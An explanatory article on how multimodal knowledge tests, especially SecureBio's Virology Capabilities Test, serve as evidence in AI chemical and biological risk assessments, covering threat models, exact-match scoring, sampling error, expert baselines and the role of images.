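# Multimodal knowledge tests as evidence in chemical and biological risk assessment of AI systems

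## What are these tests, and what danger are they meant to detect?

A multimodal knowledge test uses a fixed set of questions, many of which combine text with an image, to measure what an AI model knows and can infer. AI developers run such tests before they release a model, as part of checking whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built by the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio. The first version has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image, according to SecureBio's post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

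The models are large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learned biology from the papers, books and online discussions in their training data. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives two reasons for worrying about biology in particular. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also weakened some of the material obstacles that used to protect everyone by default. Anthropic still describes this as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and reports healthy internal disagreement about how high the risk is.

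### The feared event

Biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, gives the simplest explanation, which is that most people do not want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the training and resources to build a biological weapon. In the United States alone, nearly 10,000 people earn PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of them turn to terrorism.

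The fear is that AI will give would-be attackers the skill they lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that it could give powerful help to "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and let experts do more damage than they could before. No AI-enabled biological attack has happened, so the case for concern rests on indirect evidence, such as test scores.

Developers state such fears as threat models, which are descriptions of who might do the harm and by what route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives a working pair. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release.)

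- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering is Anthropic's example of a basic background.
- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic spells this out with a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists. If the model lets the team do without that person, from design of the agent through to deployment, it has crossed the threshold.

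Neither definition contains a number, and words like "significantly" require judgement. Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed CB-1, and it treats Opus 5 as having crossed it.

The VCT relates to the first threat. Anthropic lists it among its CB-1 tests and uses quite different tasks for CB-2, such as designing biological sequences from a small set of measurements. This division makes sense because a strong team presumably already has people who can fix a failed experiment that uses standard methods. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and troubleshooting support from AI, but little new basic competence. They also distinguish between lone individuals, who gain information but remain short of labour and skill,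 organised groups, which can pool both, and insiders, who get past checks that would stop an outsider. States start with so much capability that their relative gain may be small, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms because of their other resources.

### From intent to release

An attacker must complete several steps to cause harm with a chemical or biological weapon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe one version of these steps in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The attacker chooses an agent and a target, acquires materials, equipment and people, produces the agent, prepares it for delivery and deploys it. The attacker must also stay safe and avoid discovery. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight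 LLMs* (2025) divides a similar process into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

An attacker must complete every necessary step to succeed, so how much a model matters depends on which steps the attacker could already manage. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, compares this to a ladder leading up to a gate. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training or a laboratory. AI can add some of the missing rungs, but the attempt still fails if others remain missing, as when an attacker has a perfect explanation of an experiment but not the materials for it.

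A troubleshooting test covers one part of this chain, the point in the laboratory work when something has gone wrong and the worker needs advice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, shows how a developer might link the test to a threat. Its sample threat model features a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and it assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups. If so, it would be worrying if a model could give PhD-level advice on technique in a form that a beginner can use, and the troubleshooting test serves as a proxy for that ability.

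The test leaves out much of the chain. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations focus on. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack suggests that this gap is real. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made a nerve agent and killed 14 people with it, but the toll could have been far higher. On Manheim's account, the cult's failure lay in how and where it released the agent, which even a perfect virology test would not have measured.

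The VCT also doesn't measure hazard directly. SecureBio left out a small portion of virology that it judged too dangerous, and the remaining methods are standard and used daily in beneficial research. Inferring weapons risk from the test assumes that harmful experiments are similar enough to ordinary ones that a model that can troubleshoot ordinary virology experiments can probably troubleshoot some harmful ones too.

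### Why troubleshooting, and why pictures

Experiments often fail the first few times. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on what would count as convincing evidence of danger, the molecular biologist Erika DeBenedictis compares a new laboratory protocol to a recipe for meringues. The first batch will probably disappoint because the cook's oven and kitchen differ a little from the recipe writer's. Following the instructions more carefully may not help, and the cook needs to know how to interpret that particular failure.

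The kitchen example also shows how a troubleshooting question differs from an exam question. An exam question might ask which proteins let egg white hold a foam. A troubleshooting question would list what the cook did, show a photograph of a flat meringue leaking liquid, and ask which changes would have prevented the problem. A student could look up the answer to the exam question, but experience with failed meringues makes the troubleshooting question easier to answer.

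The photograph is included because, as SecureBio points out, laboratory workers must interpret ambiguous results and often do so visually. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's post recalls that doctoral students seeking help showed colleagues pictures of their cells or gels (slabs in which molecules separate into visible bands), along with pages from the lab notebook. A model that handles only text depends on the user to describe what is in the dish, and a novice may not know which features to describe.

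The colleagues in those conversations supplied tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people learn by doing or from one another and seldom write down. Anthropic uses the term for two different things: skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising the subtle visual cues that a reaction is ready, and received wisdom, such as a step that everyone in a laboratory follows but that is missing from written protocols. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) further distinguishes tacit-knowledge questions from troubleshooting questions. The answers to its tacit-knowledge questions are obscure to anyone outside the field, so finding them means knowing the right people or tracking down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers. Only people who have tried the protocol themselves know the answers to its troubleshooting questions.

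These tests can include only questions whose answers can be put into words, which limits what a high score can mean. A model may correctly explain why a culture died and still be unable to give its user the manual skill the work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, names sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye as skills that demonstration may convey better than text. A model that accepts images might help a user judge the health of cells, but it is harder to see how it would help with sterile technique.

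Researchers also disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. The traditional view makes it one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) starts from that view when it warns that models may be lowering the barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge it in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, though making an explosive is different from making a virus. A pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 weakly supports their view. All the participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, including those who had only the internet, but there were only eight of them and the tasks were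 easy.

How much the VCT matters depends on this dispute. If the sceptics are right and determined novices mostly get through laboratory work unaided, the world is more dangerous than the traditional view implies, but expert troubleshooting from a model adds less to the danger because novices have less need of it. The VCT matters most if novices do get stuck and words and pictures are enough to help them continue.

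### The other kinds of evidence

Developers ultimately want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than with other resources such as the internet. Uplift always depends on the comparison, so the same model could show large uplift over a search engine and none over a rival model. Gupta and colleagues compare the model with public tools such as a search engine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared a new model, Beam, with another model, Kimi K3, because the aim was to learn what Beam's release would add. Gupta and colleagues also separate generative uplift, where the model helps to write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps to improve an existing plan.

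A knowledge test does not measure uplift, because no person takes part except to set the standard of comparison. It is popular anyway. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of the biorisk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. They are easy to compare across models and over time. Developers combine them with four other kinds of evidence:

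- **Tasks for AI agents** test whether a model can do multi-step work with software tools. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, contrasts the VCT, which covers only single-turn exchanges, with SecureBio's ABC-Bench, where agents write scripts and protocols for biological tasks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialised biology software, a skill closer to the CB-2 threat.
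- **Expert red-teaming** puts specialists in front of the model to search for dangerous assistance. As Gupta and colleagues note, it is good at proving that a failure exists and poor at showing whether the model helps non-experts systematically.
- **Uplift studies** give people a task and compare those who have the model with those who do not. Many stop at a written plan. The Beam trial did, and so could not capture laboratory skill or troubleshooting.
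- **Wet-lab trials** are uplift studies in which participants carry out physical laboratory work, using harmless materials. They come closest to the feared event, and they are slow and expensive.

Developers do not gather all of this evidence for every model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without red-teaming sessions or uplift trials, because it judged that the model did not exceed the capabilities of an earlier one. In such cases, the risk assessment relies more on knowledge tests.

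### Ruling danger out, and ruling it in

Rule-out evidence suggests that a danger is absent, while rule-in evidence suggests that it is present. A single test can provide strong evidence of one kind and weak evidence of the other, as McCaslin and colleagues show with an invented example. A developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence in favour, and a reason to test further. The two results differ in strength because the test is easier than the real task. A model that cannot pick the right answer from a list is unlikely to be able to guide someone through laboratory work, but many models that can pick it might still fail to do so.

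A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Among 100 models, 20 are dangerous, meaning they could coach a novice through the work. If 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones pass the test, then 19 dangerous and 48 harmless models pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 28%. One dangerous model and 32 harmless ones fail, so a failure lowers the chance to about 3%.

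This reassurance holds only if dangerous models pass the tests, and a model can fail by refusing to answer. A refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that on one of OpenAI's tests, human experts score roughly 20% and the company's released models score about 0% because they always refuse. The models' score reflects their safeguards, which a determined user may find a way around, so it is not evidence that they know less than the experts.

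Developers therefore also test a helpful-only version, the model without its safeguards. Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots of Opus 5 and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score across the snapshots as an estimate of the most the model can do. Developers commonly run biological evaluations before adding safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Still, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it extremely likely that evaluations will miss some threats or fail to reveal everything a model can do. Evaluators can partly compensate by using access that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the model.

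A developer may become unable to rule out a dangerous capability without having evidence that the model has it. This happened with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic added stronger protections because, as scores improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model gave dangerous help to people with basic scientific training. It had not shown that the model gave such help, and it described the decision as precautionary.

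## How are the questions written and scored?

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged just under six years. It reached some by cold email and met others at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. The virologists wrote questions about problems from their own experiments, and 68 contributors supplied more than 500 questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says 57 virologists helped to develop the test. Neither account explains the difference, though perhaps some contributors had no question in the final set.

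Other experts then reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions, which normally means that writer and reviewer do not know each other's identity. SecureBio does not say whether the reviewers answered each question before they saw the proposed answer. That would have been a stricter check on the proposed answers, which every score depends on.

Non-experts also tried the questions with web search, and SecureBio removed any that they could answer. This filter makes the test somewhat relevant to uplift, because a model adds little if it supplies an answer that a novice could already find with a search engine. Review and filtering removed more than a third of the submissions, leaving 322 questions in the first version, 101 of them without an image.

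The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the images as original micrographs (pictures taken through a microscope) and photographs. Originality is useful because a published picture may be in a model's training data, along with the caption that explains it. The Forum, which supported the project through its AI Safety Fund, says safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the questions.

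SecureBio left general molecular and cellular biology out of the VCT, along with the most hazardous virology. It tests some related areas separately. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. The VCT falls between the two, covering virology methods with both beneficial and harmful uses.

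ProtocolQA, part of a biology test suite called LAB-Bench, uses a less laborious method that starts from published protocols. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the test's makers changed or deleted individual steps, and the model has to find the change that would fix the procedure. Epoch AI considers this more artificial and less challenging than the VCT. It is unclear how well planted errors resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. VCT contributors start from something that actually went wrong, so there may be no correct version to look up.

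### The second version

The July 2026 release, VCT-V2, has 279 questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of them require an image and 107 do not. That is 49 fewer image questions and six more text-only questions than in the old version, so SecureBio must have written or reworked at least six text-only questions. All six could be old image questions from which an editor removed a picture that added nothing.

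Neither the Beam report nor *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, the SecureBio post that announced the revision, gives a reason for it. The post, by Seth Donoughe, the departing head of SecureBio's AI group, and his colleague Ben Mueller, simply calls the new version the VCT's "successor". One guess is that doubts about some of the official answers prompted the revision. Another is that it was a response to a problem Donoughe raises in the post: a test made from expert knowledge can't measure further progress once models outperform the experts.

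A VCT score is now hard to interpret without the version number. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* used the 101 text-only questions of the first version, and the Beam report used the 107 of the second. Both describe their questions as the text-only subset of the VCT, but the two sets differ, and it is unclear how many questions they share.

### Exact-match scoring

People and models can answer VCT questions in free text or by choosing from a list. The Beam report uses the recommended multiple-response format, in which each question lists four to ten statements and any number of them may be correct. Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, describes the statements as factors in the experiment that may or may not be relevant or worth changing.

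Exact-match scoring gives credit only when the model selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. The Beam report writes the rule as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The expression 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ] equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they differ in any way. The formula gives the fraction of questions for which the two sets are identical.

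An invented question about bread shows how strict this is. A baker let a loaf rise for 20 minutes in a cold kitchen, baked it briefly and sliced it straight from the oven. A photograph shows a pale crust and a dense, gummy interior. Which changes would probably have helped?

- A. Letting the dough rise for longer
- B. Baking the loaf for longer
- C. Letting the loaf cool before slicing it
- D. Adding more water to the dough
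- E. Lowering the oven temperature

The correct set is A, B and C. A model scores 1 if it selects exactly those three statements. It scores 0 if it selects only A and B, although it has judged four of the five statements correctly. It also scores 0 if it selects only D and E, which means it has judged all five incorrectly.

Under this rule, blind guessing rarely succeeds. Someone who tosses a coin for each of four statements has a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of getting the whole question right. With ten statements, the chance is 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%). On an ordinary exam question with four options and one right answer, a guess succeeds 25% of the time.

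Exact-match scoring also stretches differences in knowledge. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all k statements right is p multiplied by itself k times. The results look like this:

| Accuracy on each statement | 4 statements | 6 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
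| 78% | 37.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 53.1% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 59.9% |

Human experts average about 22% on the VCT, and some recent models score a little over 50%. With six statements per question, per-statement accuracies of 78% and 90% would produce roughly those scores. On this reading, an expert who scores 22% still judges most statements correctly, and the model's lead is about 12 percentage points per statement rather than 30, though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. Marking a whole question wrong for one error is also defensible, because one bad piece of advice among five good ones can ruin an experiment.

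The assumption of independence is probably false. The statements in a question all concern the same scenario, so someone who understands what went wrong will tend to judge them all correctly. Suppose that a person understands one question in five and tosses a coin for each statement in the rest. With six statements per question, that person scores about 21%, much like the expert in the table, but judges only 60% of the statements correctly. Readers cannot distinguish these two people by exact-match score alone, but they could if developers also published accuracy per statement.

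The table also shows that longer lists lower scores. At 90% accuracy per statement, going from four statements to ten cuts the score almost in half. If the mix of list lengths changed between the first version and VCT-V2, a model's score could change even if its accuracy per statement stayed the same.

Although the scoring is harsh, the answer choices give test-takers help that a laboratory worker would not have, because a failed experiment does not come with a list of possible causes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a novice who worked on VCT questions without an AI model described relying on the facts in the question and "the boundaries set by the answer choices themselves", and compared the exercise to a logic puzzle. Another participant, who took the molecular biology test with a model's help, asked the model to write out a procedure and then checked which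 answer choices appeared in it.

### Refusals and formatting

A score can also fall for reasons unrelated to biology. On the VCT, the Beam report marks a refusal as a wrong answer and does not count refusals separately. It also gives no credit when a model runs out of space before it answers. The instructions used a dollar sign to mark where the chosen letters should go, and some models copied the sign into their answers, which the scoring software then treated as missing. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, removed the dollar signs before marking. Leaving them in would have made those models' scores too low.

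SecureBio handles refusals differently in its 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reports how often each model refused and also uses a refusal-corrected score, which covers only the questions the model answered. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, its raw score is 36% and its corrected score is 60%. The corrected score is a better guide to knowledge, but a model's refusals determine which questions count towards it. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology test and outscored the GPT-5.5 version on the rest, which may have been easier or harder than the full test.

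### Sampling error

The VCT contains a few hundred questions out of the many that its contributors might have written. Another set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The margin of error for a score of 52% on the 322 questions of the first version is about 5.5 percentage points. On the 107 text-only questions of VCT-V2, it is about 9.5 points. That is wide compared with the gaps between models. In the Beam report, the top model on VCT-V2 leads Beam, which tied for third, by 4.4 points.

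Developers often report much smaller margins. SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 version a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% on the first version of the VCT, from at least ten runs through the test. It does not define the ± figure, but a number that small can only describe variation between runs. Models usually produce answers with some randomness, so the same model may get a question right in one run and wrong in another. Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of this randomness on the score. If 0.3 is the standard error of ten runs, a single run typically landed about one point from the average, or about three questions.

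Repeating the test gives a precise score for these 322 questions but is almost no help in predicting how the model would do on 322 others. The same caution applies to the Beam report, which ran each model three times and pooled the results. That makes 321 attempts at the text-only subset, but still only 107 questions. Using 321 in the formula would give a margin of 5.5 points, which is too narrow. The extra runs do shrink the 9.5-point margin for 107 questions a little, because they reduce the effect of chance in a single run.

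A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score's margin of error suggests, provided that both models answered the same questions. Unusually hard questions lower both scores, so their effect largely cancels out of the difference. The difference depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose two models take the 322-question test, and one gets 167 right and the other 151, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on that gap would be about 7.7 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But suppose both models got the same 137 questions right and the same 141 wrong. They then differ on only 44 questions, of which the first model got 30 right and the second 14. The margin of error shrinks to about 4 points, so the lead is probably real.

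A reader can do this calculation only with the results for each question, or at least the number of questions on which the models differed. Comparing models also depends on similar test conditions. SecureBio says it scores every model on its public benchmark dashboard with the same pipeline and settings. Readers seldom have that assurance when they compare scores from different developers. For example, Beam and the GPT-5.5 version both scored 52%, but Beam took the text-only questions of VCT-V2 and the GPT-5.5 version took all of the original VCT, so their equal scores are very weak evidence of equal ability.

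### The expert reference score

SecureBio had expert virologists take the test to find out what a good score would be. Because a specialist in one group of virology methods may never have used another, each expert received a subset of questions matched to the areas in which they had declared themselves competent. They averaged 22.1%, which is the expert reference score for the first version. The experts could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

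Matching questions to each expert's specialty makes the expert baseline more demanding than one from testing virologists on virology in general. It also complicates comparisons, because the experts' 22.1% comes from many small, tailored tests, while a model's headline score comes from the whole set. SecureBio avoids this problem in its percentile figures by comparing the model with each expert on the questions that expert was given, then counting how many experts it beats. It used this method to report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists.

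Percentiles have a different weakness, because a short subset gives a noisy score. An expert who would get 22% of such questions right on average could score anywhere from 4% to 40% on a subset of 20. In an extreme case, on another SecureBio test called World-Class Biology, the GPT-5.5 version beat every expert except one, who SecureBio notes had answered only two questions.

Expert reference scores from different tests, or from different versions of a test, are not interchangeable. The Beam report gives an expert score of 21.1% for the text-only questions of VCT-V2. For the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, it cites levels of 33% and 31%, which SecureBio describes as above the median expert. The 22.1% is a mean, and a few very high scores can raise a mean well above the median, so "better than the average expert" may mean different things on different tests.

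All of these figures describe an expert working alone, but people in laboratories, like the doctoral students in SecureBio's account, usually ask colleagues for help. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts performs on the VCT. If a few virologists working together can score 60%, then a model at 52% is roughly a substitute for having colleagues. If the group also scores in the twenties, the questions may be flawed.

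### An answer key built on consensus

The low expert score casts some doubt on the test itself. According to SecureBio, each official answer represents the consensus of a few virologists on the right way to solve the problem. But other virologists match that consensus less than a quarter of the time, even when they answer questions in their own specialities with internet access.

SecureBio's explanation is that each expert knows only part of the field, while a model is trained on papers, forums and patents from across it, so its answers reflect something like the wisdom of the crowd. This fits how contributors wrote the questions, since each drew on personal experience that another specialist might lack. It also fits exact-match scoring, under which small gaps in knowledge produce low scores.

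The less flattering explanation is that some of the official answers are wrong, or are one defensible view among several. Donoughe gives this some support, reporting that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. A reviewer might also accept a plausible answer on reading it but give a different one if asked the question without seeing that answer.

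Exact-match scoring magnifies any such errors. If the key is wrong about 2% of statements, and the errors fall at random, about 11% of six-statement questions will have a faulty answer, so a perfect virologist would score 89%. If the key is wrong about 5%, that score drops to 74%. Nobody outside SecureBio can say what the highest achievable score really is, so it is hard to know how much room for improvement a score of 52% leaves.

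Errors in the answer key mostly lower scores, because a model that gives the right answer loses the point and is unlikely to make the same mistake as the key by chance. High scores are therefore fairly reliable despite these errors, but a low score can understate what a model knows. This is a problem because developers use the test to rule out danger.

SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently gave answers that conflicted with the key. Agreement among several models does not prove the key wrong, because they were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistake. Asking more experts is also of limited use once the models outperform most of them.

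Donoughe would rather judge answers by experiment, asking models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has yet run. He concedes that this cannot settle the value of a new idea or a research direction. Troubleshooting questions are better suited to experimental testing, because someone can repeat the failed experiment with the proposed change and see whether it works. Doing so for all 279 questions would be slow and expensive, but only the disputed ones need it.

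## What do images add to a text-only test?

A picture in a troubleshooting question can test three abilities: seeing what is there, knowing what it means and deciding what to do next. A school experiment shows how these abilities differ. A pupil wants to separate the dyes in a black felt-tip pen. She draws a pencil line near the bottom of a strip of filter paper, puts a dot of ink on the line and stands the strip in a glass of water. The water should climb the paper and carry the dyes up at different speeds. After half an hour the strip is almost blank, so she photographs the glass and asks an AI model for help. In the photograph the water is grey and the pencil line is below the surface.

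The correct advice is for the pupil to start again with the line above the water. A model that reads images poorly might miss the grey water and suggest a fresh pen. Another might describe the scene correctly but conclude that the ink is waterproof, although waterproof ink would have stayed on the paper. A third might work out that the ink dissolved into the water but recommend a bigger dot, which would also wash off. Exact-match scoring would give all three models zero, and nobody could tell from the score which ability each one lacked.

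A model that misreads the image will usually get the later stages of the problem wrong too. If it gets each of three independent stages right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a person described the image accurately for the model, only two stages would remain, and it would succeed 64% of the time. So when scores on image questions rise from one model to the next, the newer model may be better at interpreting images, at virology, or at both.

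The picture may also be unnecessary. If the pupil had mentioned that she put the dot one centimetre from the end of the strip and poured in two centimetres of water, a careful reader could have solved the problem without looking at the picture. SecureBio describes 221 questions in the first version of the VCT as containing an image, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 172 questions in VCT-V2 as requiring one. It is unclear from either description how many of these questions a model could answer without the image.

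### Hard tests without pictures

If pictures were the main reason the VCT is hard, similar tests without pictures should be much easier. Four text-only tests allow a rough check.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the closest to a school exam. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, all about potentially hazardous knowledge. Epoch AI compares many of them to a science quiz and suggests this is because the test's main purpose was to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, which does not require realistic laboratory problems. Scores on the biology part have levelled off well below 100%. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, interprets such plateaus as signs of saturation and of errors in the questions.

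SecureBio modelled two tests on the VCT but left out the images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100. Both use multiple-response questions and exact-match scoring.

World-Class Biology, also from SecureBio, has 96 questions grouped into 46 research scenarios. The model answers in its own words, and a grader checks each answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid.

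The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, from Meta, gives scores for four open models on WMDP, the MBCT, the HPCT and the text-only subset of the VCT. None of the four models saw a picture in any of these tests:

| Model | WMDP biology | MBCT | HPCT | VCT text-only subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 27.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 40.7% |
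| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 32.7% | 31.2% | 23.8% |

Every model scored between 38 and 59 percentage points lower on the SecureBio tests than on WMDP. Pictures cannot explain any of that.

Scoring probably explains much of the gap between WMDP and the SecureBio tests. Meta also built its own text-only test of laboratory know-how, with 200 questions that have one right answer and 100 that can have several. The four models scored 70–77% on the single-answer questions and 29–42% on the others, a drop of 31 to 41 points. Some of the drop may come from differences in the questions' content, and guessing is also more likely to succeed when only one answer is right. Even so, the drop within this one test is as large as most of the gap between WMDP and the SecureBio tests.

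The content of the questions seems to explain some of the rest. All four models scored 7 to 15 points lower on the VCT's text-only questions than on the MBCT, although the two tests share a format and a scoring rule. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. The agreement among the models is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they all took the same questions, and an unusually hard batch would have lowered every score.

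Human experts also score low on questions without pictures. They scored 21.1% on the text-only subset of VCT-V2, close to their 22.1% on the full first version. If the median expert scores only a little below SecureBio's reference levels of 33% for the MBCT and 31% for the HPCT, experts do roughly ten points better on these text-only copies of the VCT than on the VCT itself. Subject matter is a more likely explanation for that gap than the absence of pictures, because experts do no better on the VCT's own text-only questions.

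The same caution applies to newer models. In SecureBio's assessment, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full VCT, which includes pictures, and 64.7% on the text-only HPCT, a gap of almost 13 points. Beam scored 52% on the text-only subset of VCT-V2 and 61% on the HPCT, a gap of 9 points with no pictures in either test. Most of the GPT-5.5 version's gap could therefore be due to the HPCT being easier for current models.

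World-Class Biology is harder for people than any of these. According to SecureBio, a score of 14% is above the average for the PhD-level biologists who took it. The test has neither pictures nor lists of statements, so content alone can make a biology test too hard for most specialists. It did not stay hard for models for long, though. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

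These tests are imperfect controls for the VCT because SecureBio did not design them as controls. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) explains that each one targets a distinct part of the capability that matters for misuse. Beam scored 48.5% on the MBCT and 61% on the HPCT, a difference of 12.5 points between two text-only tests with the same format. A gap of that size between picture questions and text questions could therefore easily have nothing to do with pictures. Still, the evidence points towards troubleshooting content and strict scoring as the main reasons the VCT is hard.

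### Picture questions against text questions

Comparing scores within the VCT is more direct. OpenAI's o3 is one model with published results on both the full set and the text-only subset. SecureBio reports that it scored 43.8% on the full first version. Justen found that it scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only subset, or about 44%, assuming the usual expert score of 22.1%.

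A reader can work out o3's score on the picture questions from these figures. If T is its score on the 101 text-only questions, its score on the 221 picture questions is:

(322 × 43.8% − 101 × T) / 221

If o3's text-only score, T, was 44%, its picture score was also about 44%. But "twice as well" is a round figure, so T could have been higher or lower. If T was 50%, the picture score was 41%, which would make the picture questions nine points harder for o3 than the text-only ones. If T was 40%, the picture score was about 46%, which would make them between five and six points easier.

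Justen's results also show that the text-only questions are hard. The best score on them rose more than fourfold among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. If o3 scored about 44%, the best model at the start of that period scored 11% or less on questions that contained no images.

SecureBio's dashboard of evaluation scores covers more than three years of models, which may allow the same calculation for other models. More pairs of scores would not remove the main problem, which is that the text-only subset contains different questions. A virologist who contributes a question presumably adds a picture when the failure is visible, as with dying cells or a smeared gel, and leaves it out when the mistake is in a plan or a calculation. The two groups of questions may therefore differ in topic, in how much the text hints at the answer, and in how many statements they list. If the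 picture questions happen to cover easier topics, o3 could lose many points by misreading images and still score about the same on both groups.

Comparing scores on questions with and without images has given strange results in other fields. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tested a model on 697 questions from the US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators. The model scored 71.3% on the 136 questions with a figure and 47.2% on the 561 without one. This 24-point gap may reflect the subjects tested rather than any help from the figures, because the figures were unevenly spread across subjects that probably differed in difficulty.

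The researchers then let the model look up passages of reference text. Its score rose by 15.0 points on the text-only questions and fell by 8.8 points on those with figures, to about 62% on both. The gap disappeared even though the model's ability to see had not changed. On the VCT, two models could likewise have different gaps between their text-only and image scores because one knows more written virology.

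*KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) combined 134 text-only questions with 147 picture questions from the 2022 Korean medical licensing exam, and models scored an average of 4.0 points higher on the text-only ones. Having to read a picture might make a question slightly harder for models, or the examiners might have used pictures for harder cases.

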